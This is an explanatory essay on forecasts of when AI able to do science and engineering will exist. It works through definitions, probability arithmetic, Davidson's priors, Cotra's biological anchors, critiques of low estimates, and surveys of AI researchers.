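# Will AI capable of science and engineering exist by 2035 or by 2100? The evidence, and how AI's effect on its own development changes the estimates

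## What is being forecast, and how to state it as a probability

STEM-capable AI is AI with the general reasoning ability to match capable human scientists across the hard sciences, engineering and mathematics. AI researchers, forecasters and AI companies publish estimates of when such a system, or something near it, will exist, and these range from 2027 into the next century. The date matters because AI is a product of science and engineering, so a machine able to do all of that work could take over the design of its successors. AI systems already do part of this design work, which also makes the date harder to forecast, because past rates of progress become a poor guide to future ones if AI's help grows.

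Forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different things. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out in November 2026 that people may use AI "timelines" to mean the time until a system with particular abilities exists, until AI has some effect in the physical world, or until humans in practice no longer do AI research. The questions about 2035 and 2100 concern only whether a system with the right abilities exists.

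### What counts as being able to do science

The idea comes from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. By April 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, arguably met some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with roughly human breadth of ability. Bensinger wanted a higher bar, which he called "STEM-level AGI" in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published by MIRI. He meant whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory even though evolution never selected them for either. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, lacks this ability because it can reason only about positions on a Go board.

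A month later, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he defined STEM-level AGI as AI with the "basic mental machinery" needed to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do. Such a system might still be bad at physics if, like many clever people, it had never learned the field.

His two examples are more concrete. He expected nobody to automate open-heart surgery with a high success rate in a messy, ordinary operating theatre until someone had built STEM-level AGI. He expected the same of matching a smart human across all the scientific work in one hard science. He granted that a narrow system could in principle do either job without being able to reason about other sciences, but thought that in practice engineers would arrive at a general reasoner first, much as evolution did. If he is right, a robot surgeon that met his standard would be strong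 evidence that STEM-level AGI already existed, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that it didn't.

The weak point of this definition is the word "machinery", which Bensinger conceded in a footnote is vague. Someone might compare GPT-4 to the young John von Neumann, who could not yet do the mathematics that made him famous but whose brain would predictably grow into it, and conclude that GPT-4 already had the machinery. Bensinger disagreed about GPT-4, but to avoid the dispute he suggested turning one of his examples into a definition based on performance: AI that can match smart human performance in a specific hard science, across all the work humans do in it.

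Readers asked which humans Bensinger meant. He answered that the AI should be at least as productive as a scientist who makes varied and original contributions to a field that requires a good understanding of the physical world. It need not be Nobel-level, and there may be a few things that humans can do and it cannot. When asked for a percentile in the discussion under *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he guessed the top 5% of Americans with STEM doctorates, but said he was not sure. He also wanted to include the ability to run experiments and use physical tools.

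The two readings differ on whether laboratory handwork counts. It counts under the performance reading, because handwork is part of what chemists do, but not under the machinery reading, because a chemist who loses the use of her hands can still reason as well as before. A system that reasons like a first-rate chemist but cannot hold a pipette would therefore meet the machinery reading, but might be years from meeting the performance reading, depending on progress in robotics.

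STEM-capable AI, as defined at the outset, takes something from each. It requires demonstrated performance, so latent ability doesn't count, but the performance required is in reasoning. This includes choosing problems, framing hypotheses, designing experiments and machines, proving theorems, and explaining unexpected results. A human technician may do the physical work. If the AI had to do that work too, the estimate for 2035 would fall somewhat, and the estimate for 2100 would fall much less, since robotics would have most of a century to catch up.

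The word "exist" is also ambiguous, though less so. Bensinger dates the invention of STEM-level AGI to when a developer correctly recognises that it could build a working system within a year. Waiting until the finished system runs would put the date a year or so later, which could matter a little for 2035 but is negligible for 2100.

### Language models, scaffolding and paradigms

None of this specifies how the system works, and Bensinger was unsure whether GPT-style models would ever be as good at science as smart humans. GPT-4 and its successors are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of text, using an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments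 more likely.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem, and a checker scores the attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Predicting text teaches a model to imitate what people have written. Reinforcement learning can in principle take it further where someone can score the results reliably, which is much easier for a computer program than for a new theory in geology.

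Scaffolding is the ordinary software around the model. It may give the model a search engine and a place to run code, keep notes for it between steps, let it try a problem fifty times, or divide a job among many copies. A model can fail at a task with one scaffold and succeed with another, so it makes sense to forecast what the model and its scaffold can do together.

A new paradigm would be a way of building AI whose core learning method differs from that of today's LLMs. Larger networks and better practice tasks and scaffolds are improvements within the existing paradigm. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of AI progress, Daniel Kokotajlo names two limits of present systems that he finds especially plausible: they may be poor at learning continually as they work, and they may need too much data. The border between an improvement and a new paradigm is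 blurry, but most people would call a fix for the first limit an improvement if it modestly changed existing training and a new paradigm if it replaced that training. The probability of STEM-capable AI by a given date covers every route, so a new paradigm affects it only through the time it would take to find one.

### The milestones in published forecasts

Almost no published forecast uses the term "STEM-capable AI". The available forecasts are for related milestones, and each needs adjusting before it applies to this question.

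In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions exclude jobs that require being human, such as jury service, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

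The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones. Its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. Metaculus, a website where members post and update probabilities, runs two long-standing questions about "general AI", each resolved by a fixed set of tests. Transformative AI is an older term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

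| Milestone | What has to happen | Compared with STEM-capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Harder: it adds all other work, handwork included, and a test of cost |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Harder; on paper about the same as HLMI |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Probably harder, in that it comes later: the effect has to follow the ability |
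| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a typed Turing test, a common-sense reading test, a school mathematics exam and a video game | Much easier |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a long adversarial Turing test, broad exam questions and programming problems, and assembles a model car | Easier in reasoning, with some handwork added |
| SAR | AI can replace all human researchers at an AI company | Somewhat easier: one field, with nearly all the work on computers |
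| TED-AI | AI can automate all white-collar work | Roughly equal: broader than science, and without handwork |

How close SAR is to STEM-capable AI depends on how far skill carries over between fields. If Bensinger is right that an AI that masters one science can soon learn the others, the two are nearly the same milestone. If developers have to train each skill separately, with scored practice in each field, AI will learn to do AI research early, because experiments in that field run on computers and produce numerical scores, and the rest of science could lag by years.

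The closest match is TED-AI, a system at least as good as the best specialists in almost every kind of mental work. To make this precise, the AI Futures Project imagines placing the system in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, and asks whether it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Scientists hold a small share of those jobs, so a system could pass this test and still be weak at original physics, though it would then fail the broader requirement to match the best specialists.

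The same label can refer to milestones of very different difficulty. Another survey of machine-learning researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used HLMI for machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, a much lower bar than every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, defines HLMI as carrying out most human professions as well as a typical human, and applies that definition to results that Grace and colleagues obtained with a stricter one.

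Even careful definitions do not guarantee that respondents interpret a question as intended. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave all occupations a 50% chance of being automated by a date about 70 years later than the date they gave for all tasks, though the two events should be nearly the same. The gap was still 56 years in the next survey of the series, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest that some respondents may have read "occupations" as including physical work, or as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction. Given this discrepancy, neither date is reliable to the nearest decade.

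### Annual chances and cumulative probabilities

The probability that the system arrives "by 2035" is cumulative, so it covers every year up to and including 2035. It cannot fall as the date moves later. It depends on the annual chance of arrival, which is the chance that the system arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before.

Suppose AI capable of science and engineering has a constant 5% annual chance of arriving, starting in 2027. The chance that it does not arrive in the nine years from 2027 to 2035 is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so the chance that it arrives by 2035 is about 37%. Adding 5% nine times gives 45%, which is too high because each year's 5% applies only if the AI has not already arrived. Over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, the same annual chance gives about 98%. In general, if the annual chance is a constant *h*, the chance of arrival within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

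| Annual chance from 2027 | By 2035 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 52% |
| 5% | 37% | 98% |
| 10% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| Either 1% or 10%, with equal odds | 35% | 76% |

The last row is the most realistic of the four, because nobody knows the annual chance and the uncertainty is largely about facts that stay the same from year to year, such as whether existing methods are enough. A forecaster who thinks 1% and 10% equally likely gets about the same answer for 2035 as one who is sure of 5%. For 2100, the first gets 76% and the second gets 98%. A modest annual chance becomes near-certainty over many years only if it really exists in each of them, so the estimate for 2100 depends mostly on how likely it is that something permanently prevents such AI.

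Forecasters can estimate either the probability of an event by a fixed year or the year by which its probability reaches a fixed level. The two methods should give consistent answers, but when Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI both ways, people given fixed years put a 50% chance of it twice as far into the future as people given fixed probabilities.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

An unconditional forecast accounts for everything that might happen, including wars, bans and financial crashes. Many published forecasts are conditional. The HLMI question is conditional on science continuing "without major negative disruption", but the question about full automation of labour is not. Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

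A forecaster who wants to remove such a condition has to estimate how likely it is to hold. Suppose she gives STEM-capable AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody deliberately slows development and a 40% chance if somebody does, and she thinks a slowdown is 20% likely. Her unconditional figure is 0.8 × 70% plus 0.2 × 40%, or 64%. The correction is small because she expects a slowdown to be neither likely nor very effective. If she thought a slowdown was 50% likely and would reduce the chance of arrival to 20%, her unconditional figure would be 45%.

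The condition "if it arrives before 2100" is easier to miss. A forecaster may give a 70% chance that the system arrives this century, with a median date of 2045 if it does. Her overall probability of arrival by 2045 is then half of 70%, or 35%, because the other 30% is for arrival after 2100 or never. A headline that gives 2045 as her overall median is therefore wrong.

### Level, rate and change of rate

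Imagine a scale of ability on which AI now stands 60 points short of STEM-capable, and suppose it has been gaining 10 points a year. The 60 points concern its level, the 10 points its rate. A first-order estimate assumes that the rate stays as it was, and gives six years. (Where a measure of ability doubles at regular intervals, the thing to hold fixed is the doubling time.)

Small changes in the rate of progress can shift the date by a year or two, or mean that AI never gets there. If each year's gain is 2 points larger than the last, the gains are 10, 12, 14 and so on, and AI covers the distance in about four and a half years. If each year's gain is 1 point smaller than the last, the gains run 10, 9, 8 and so on down to zero, and they add up to only 55 points, so AI never covers the distance.

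Higher-order effects are changes in the rate of AI progress that are caused by the progress itself. The best known is feedback, in which better AI does more of the research, so the next AI comes sooner. Progress can also slow itself down, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each further gain takes more work. A pause also counts if governments or companies impose it because the latest systems frightened them. An electricity shortage with an unrelated cause does not count, even though it also changes the rate of progress.

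A rate of progress that has risen once may not keep rising. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a plot of test scores for models from Anthropic, a leading AI company, in which the line becomes about twice as steep in late 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback.) If the gain on the imaginary scale went from 10 points a year to 20 and stayed there, AI would need three years instead of six. If AI's help with its own development caused the doubling, and that help improves with every new model, the line should keep getting steeper and AI would need less than three years, unless the remaining problems get harder faster than the help improves.

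## Base rates and comparisons with the brain

Forecasters can estimate when AI will reach this level from how long ambitious research efforts usually take, or from how much computation a human brain performs and when developers will be able to afford as much. Neither method requires measuring how fast AI is improving. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used these methods to produce full forecasts in 2020 and 2021. Most of their conclusions about the next ten years are now out of date. Their conclusions about 2100 are harder to dismiss, partly because nobody can check them yet.

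### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI as a field. Each year she learns how many people worked on AI, how much computing they used, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what the systems can do. Davidson asked how probable she should consider AGI in later years. By AGI he meant software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, which is a somewhat higher bar than STEM-capable AI.

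The simplest answer comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen on each of *d* days. Laplace treated every day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and began by taking all values of that chance as equally likely. The answer is (*d* + 1)/(*d* + 2), as if she had started with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. For AI, each year without AGI counts as a failure. After 64 such years, from 1957 to 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failure in all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 65/81, which leaves about a 20% chance of success.

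Davidson thought this far too high, because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. His remedy was to let the forecaster choose her starting point. Call the first-trial probability 1/*N*, and let *v* be the number of imaginary successes she starts with. She must then start with *vN* imaginary trials, since *v*/*vN* = 1/*N*. After *n* real failures she has *v* successes in *vN* + *n* trials, so the chance for the next trial is

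*v*/(*vN* + *n*) = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. The smaller *v* is, the faster repeated failure lowers the estimated chance of success. If the estimate starts at 1/100 a year (*N* = 100) and *v* is 10, a century of failure lowers it only to 1/110. If *v* is 0.1, fifty years of failure lower it to 1/600. Davidson found both results unreasonable and preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1.

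His central first-trial probability of 1/300, with *v* set to 1, gives even odds of success within the first 299 years of effort. After 64 failures, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364. The chance of failure in every year from 2021 through 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. If AGI still does not exist at the end of 2026, the same arithmetic gives 2.4% by 2035 and 17% by 2100.

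The result depends heavily on the 1/300 figure, and Davidson considered all his evidence for it weak. He put the most trust in the record of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build. Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years, and he lowered the annual probability this implied because he had looked only at successes. The rarity of transformative inventions suggested an upper limit of about 1/130. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved each year. He had the best data for this comparison but thought it the least relevant. His final range was 1/1000 to 1/100 a year, which gives a probability of 1.5% to 8.9% by 2036.

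The long record of failure to build AGI lowers the estimated chance of success less than one might expect. Someone who starts with an estimate of 1/1000 per year would lower it only to 1/1064 after 64 years of failure. A very low forecast for 2036 therefore requires a belief, held before AI research began, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, rather than as a calendar year. Judging by the number of papers published, the field was growing about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the American research workforce as a whole, so each year contained more trials. He then defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train a single system, which was growing even faster.

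| One trial | Low | Central | High | High, with the effort starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

*Chance of AGI by 2036, from Davidson.*

The last column uses 2000 because computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around then. If serious attempts were hopeless before that, the earlier failures are very weak evidence. For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial a 30% weight and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then moved weight away from the versions that had made success by 2020 likely. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. With cautious inputs he got 1% and 5%, and with aggressive ones 18% and 35%.

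A reader who commented on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer from the research institute Epoch AI, called the framework useless, arguing that no clear-cut "first trial" exists. Davidson's method partly answers this objection. He set the first-trial probability by estimating how likely success was within the first fifty or hundred years of effort. That estimate is the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year, but there is little besides intuition to base it on.

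A worse problem, which has become clearer with time, is that Davidson's method ignores how close existing systems are to AGI. He acknowledged this and in 2021 thought it made his near-term figures too high, but today it probably makes them too low. He calculated that his central figure for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025. The method would therefore have lowered its estimate during the same years in which language models became able to write working software.

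Even the inputs she is allowed to see have grown faster than he forecast. His central case had the largest training run growing about 20,000-fold between 2020 and 2036. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, takes a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year from Epoch AI's data, and at that rate the same growth takes only about eight years. The 20% for 2100, already too large to ignore, is best read as the probability that someone who refuses to look at any AI system should accept.

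### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*, tried to estimate when somebody could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she explained that by "transformative" she meant AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years.

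She measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would match the human brain. At that rate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The *lifetime anchor* is the hypothesis that training an AI takes about that much computation.

A child, however, starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. The *evolution anchor* therefore counts the computation in every nervous system that has ever lived, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Davidson gives Cotra's figure as 10⁴¹ FLOP, while Astral Codex Ten gives it as 10⁴⁵.

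The remaining anchors lie between these two. Three of them estimate the computation needed to train a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain with the methods of 2020. This depends on the *horizon*, the amount of experience the network has to process before it gets a useful signal about whether it is improving. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the network uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second of experience and needs 10¹⁴ training examples. If each example lasts a second, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP. If each lasts an hour, it takes about 4 × 10³², and if each lasts a year, about 3 × 10³⁶. Cotra's three anchors use short, medium and long horizons. Her *genome anchor* keeps the long horizon but reduces the number of values the network must learn to about the size of the human genome, which is what evolution adjusted.

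Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors, each with a wide margin of error, and compared it with a forecast of how much computation would be affordable. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the typical requirement was roughly a trillion times higher. Her forecast centred on the early 2050s. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, summarised it in 2021 as a probability of about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

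In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think that training on short horizons might be enough, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected.

Training runs have already passed the lifetime anchor of about 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3 used about a third of that, and at 3.6-fold growth a year, the largest run would have passed the anchor in 2021 and reached several times 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. Nobody thinks the first models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP were transformative, so the anchor was too low, at least for the training methods of the time.

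Comparisons with the other anchors have to allow for better training methods, because Cotra's requirements assumed those of 2020 and a FLOP now achieves more. Astral Codex Ten reports that efficiency has improved threefold a year, so that *effective* computation, which combines quantity and efficiency, has grown 10.7-fold a year. Six years of growth at that rate from GPT-3 gives about 5 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP, a little above the one-second case in the illustration. Training runs are still far short of the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

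Astral Codex Ten goes further and argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because AI systems now do tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. That inference is shaky because Cotra's horizon refers to how often a network gets useful feedback in training, and a model that gets feedback at every word may still learn to do long tasks.

Cotra expected effective computation to grow only 3.6-fold a year, which happens to match the observed growth in raw computation alone. Covering twelve powers of ten takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Almost all of the error came from the efficiency of training methods, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. Her main source was a study of image-recognition software that found a 44-fold reduction in the computation needed over seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and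 wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Davidson used the same 44-fold figure to decide how much computation one doubling of research effort was worth, so the two forecasts rely on the same study for an input to which their results are sensitive.

The choice of anchors, which attracted most of the ridicule, mattered much less. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, expected some new method to make the whole calculation irrelevant, probably before the 2050s. No such method has appeared, but he was right that Cotra's date was too late. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two parameters, and that Cotra had taken least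 care over one of them. He was mainly concerned with hardware prices, but the complaint turned out to apply very well to training efficiency. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought she had understated her uncertainty by entering key growth rates as single numbers. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by about 2030, the date that Tom Davidson's later version of the model gives with corrected growth rates.

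For 2100 the exact anchor matters even less. From 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, effective computation growing 3.6-fold a year would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in the late 2040s. Growth may well stop before then, since spending on chips cannot outpace the economy forever. But that date is more than half a century before 2100, so if a forecaster takes the anchors seriously, her doubts about 2100 should mostly be about whether that much computation would be enough to produce AI capable of science and engineering.

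### Carlsmith's 65% and the case for less than 1%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as scientific research or engineering, and that make and carry out plans with a realistic understanding of the world. He drew on Cotra's work and surveys of experts and had no new model, so the estimate is a judgement about existing evidence and shouldn't count as further evidence.

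Carlsmith's view of low forecasts is more useful. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thought anything under 10% was strangely confident. A forecaster who gives 5% by 2070 is 95% sure that a large and growing field will miss its central aim for another half-century, and should be able to name the obstacle. Someone who has no idea when such AI will arrive can't be sure it will arrive late, so the difficulty of forecasting AI is no reason to assume a low probability, as Carlsmith added.

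Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) in a forecasting contest run by Open Philanthropy. They set a high bar, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and listed ten things that all have to go right to reach it by 2043.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
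| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Industry makes cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Industry massively expands the supply of chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail the effort | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
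| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The probabilities of the five engineering steps multiply to 1.1%. The chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is 38%, and multiplying the two gives 0.4%.

One objection is that these events are not independent. If researchers had already invented the algorithms and made them cheap to run, companies would have a strong reason to build more chips. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the authors reply that each probability already assumes success in the earlier steps. This is the correct way to multiply, but their numbers may not fully reflect that assumption, because it is hard to imagine a world in which four difficult things have already gone well and then judge how likely the fifth is.

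A critic in the same discussion made the more damaging objection that the story is "unreasonably conjunctive", because success in one area can make up for failure in another. For example, very efficient software can make expensive hardware tolerable. He compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average and answering 1/2⁵, or about 3%, as if each had to be above average, when the correct answer is one half. The authors denied making that mistake, and they do allow for AI that is more efficient than the brain when they estimate running costs.

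He also described a route that bypasses several of the steps. People learn to do research in about twenty years. An AI that learns the same way at ten times the speed would need two years, and could then help solve robotics and chip production. The author who replied agreed with much of this and said he was open to raising the 40%. His remaining doubt was that software can simulate a game of Go perfectly but not a busy road. He pointed out that driving systems had learned more slowly than teenagers despite enormous investment.

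The 16% for running costs depends on how much computation the brain does. The critic took the paper to count between one and ten million FLOP for each signal that crosses a synapse. He or she objected that software already matched people at many visual tasks with millions of times less computation than this implies. The authors replied that their case did not require precise simulation of neurons. If the critic's comparison is even roughly right, 16% is much too low.

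STEM-capable AI could exist without most of the conditions on the list, including cheap robots, a vast expansion of chip production and a price of $25 an hour. If it requires only the algorithms and the absence of derailment, the paper's figures give 60% × 38%, or about 23% by 2043. Also requiring fast learning lowers the result to 9%. Both results are rough, because the paper's probabilities are for a different milestone, but they are at least twenty times the headline figure.

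Davidson tested conjunctive reasoning by treating AGI as a hundred separate achievements, all necessary, while holding fixed the chance of success within a century. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%. Requiring many achievements makes success in the early decades very unlikely, so more of the probability falls later, and an outsider cannot tell how many achievements remain. A long list of requirements therefore lowers a forecast only for someone who knows that most of them are still unmet.

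### What could keep the 2100 figure below certainty

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied the same list to 2100 and estimated a 41% probability. Their scepticism was therefore mostly about the deadline, and only a lasting obstacle would lower the 2100 estimate much.

A ban could be such an obstacle if governments everywhere kept enforcing it. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* expected people to try to regulate AI, and guessed that rules on making particular technologies last longer than emergency measures such as those against Covid-19. A ban on large training runs alone would weaken with time. If training methods kept becoming three times more efficient each year, ten years of research would cut the computation needed for a forbidden system by a factor of about 60,000. A lasting ban would therefore have to cover research as well as data centres, and rival governments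 would have to keep trusting one another to obey it.

War, pandemic or depression could also stop the work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that each would delay such AI beyond 2043, but a delay beyond 2100 is much harder to cause. If the annual chance of arrival is 5%, a catastrophe that removes thirty years of research lowers the probability of arrival by 2100 from 98% to about 90%. A collapse would lower it further only if survivors could not rebuild a chip industry within a couple of generations.

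The remaining possibility is a barrier that nobody has identified. Human scientists are made of ordinary matter, so a physical system that can do science is certainly possible. But people might fail to find a way to build one, or the search might require as much computation as the evolution anchor suggests at a time when growth in computing is ending. Davidson's 10% for "impossible" is a reasonable allowance for such cases, though he chose it by intuition. The failures so far barely change this estimate. In his model, someone who began in 1956 with a 20% probability of impossibility and a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have raised the 20% only to 23% by 2020.

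A ban that lasts to 2100, an unrecovered collapse or an unknown barrier would each be enough to prevent arrival, so we multiply the chances of avoiding each one. If the ban has an illustrative probability of 5%, the collapse 3% and the barrier 10%, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 83%. The barrier accounts for more of the remaining 17% than the ban and the collapse together. Evidence about what AI systems can already do could also change the estimate for the barrier more than the other two.

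## What surveys and forecasting platforms say

AI researchers have knowledge of their field that base rates don't capture, though most have no special skill at forecasting. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed them four times about when machines will match people. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, defends their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Other organisations put similar questions to experienced forecasters or to anyone who wants to answer. Nearly all of these groups of respondents put the chance of AI with roughly this ability by 2100 above 50%, but their estimates for 2035 range from under 10% to well over 50%.

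### Four rounds with AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to take a survey to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. They received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. The December 2024 survey had a 10% response rate, according to Portfolio, and the team analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

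Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The researchers fit a smooth curve through each person's points, then average the curves. The headline date is the year the average curve reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's date. For example, if half the respondents were sure of 2035 and the other half were sure of 2150, the average would stay at 50% for more than a century, and the headline date could move by most of that time if a few respondents changed their minds.

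| Round | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 10% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 |

*Years by which the averaged forecasts reach each probability, from Grace and colleagues for the first three rounds and Portfolio for the last.*

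The HLMI date barely moved in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The team also expanded the survey from two venues to six in that time, but this doesn't seem to explain the change, because respondents from the original two venues gave much the same answers as everyone else. Oddly, the respondents' dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or proving publishable theorems, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of those dates moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about AI in general than about the specific tasks it would have to do.

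Respondents in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 26% by 2035. The estimate for full automation of labour by 2035 is below 10%. By 2100, the estimate for HLMI is well above 50%, while the estimate for full automation was just under 50% in the 2023 round and just over 50% in the 2024 round.

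AI Impacts surveys people who have published at certain venues. Portfolio reports that this probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because their employers publish less and less at those venues. The results of the 2024 round were more than 18 months old when they appeared in September 2026. In the 2023 sample, the expected HLMI date differed significantly by where respondents had studied, but not by years in the field or number of citations. Those with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI eleven years sooner than the rest.

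### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their answers put it 17 years away, in 2040. They asked another group for the probability of HLMI after 10, 20 and 40 years, and those answers put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057. The team doesn't know which format is more accurate, so its published estimate of 2047 gives equal weight to both, despite the 17-year difference due to question format.

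The much larger gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, about 70 years in 2023, may be partly due to the order of the questions as well as to misreadings. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They were not asked to consider hard cases before the HLMI question. They most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. If they are right, AI capable of science and engineering would arrive late in the automation of work, and HLMI would be only a little harder to reach than such AI.

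The answers about individual tasks don't fit together well either. In 2023 the 50% date was 2042 for writing a good machine-learning paper from a one-sentence question, 2045 for routinely proving theorems that top journals would publish, and 2050 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. The last date is three years after the 50% date for machines doing *every* task better than people. Only about 250 respondents were asked about each task, and perhaps some did not regard a famous open problem as a task for human workers. But respondents seem to have answered each question on its own, without a worked-out picture of the future.

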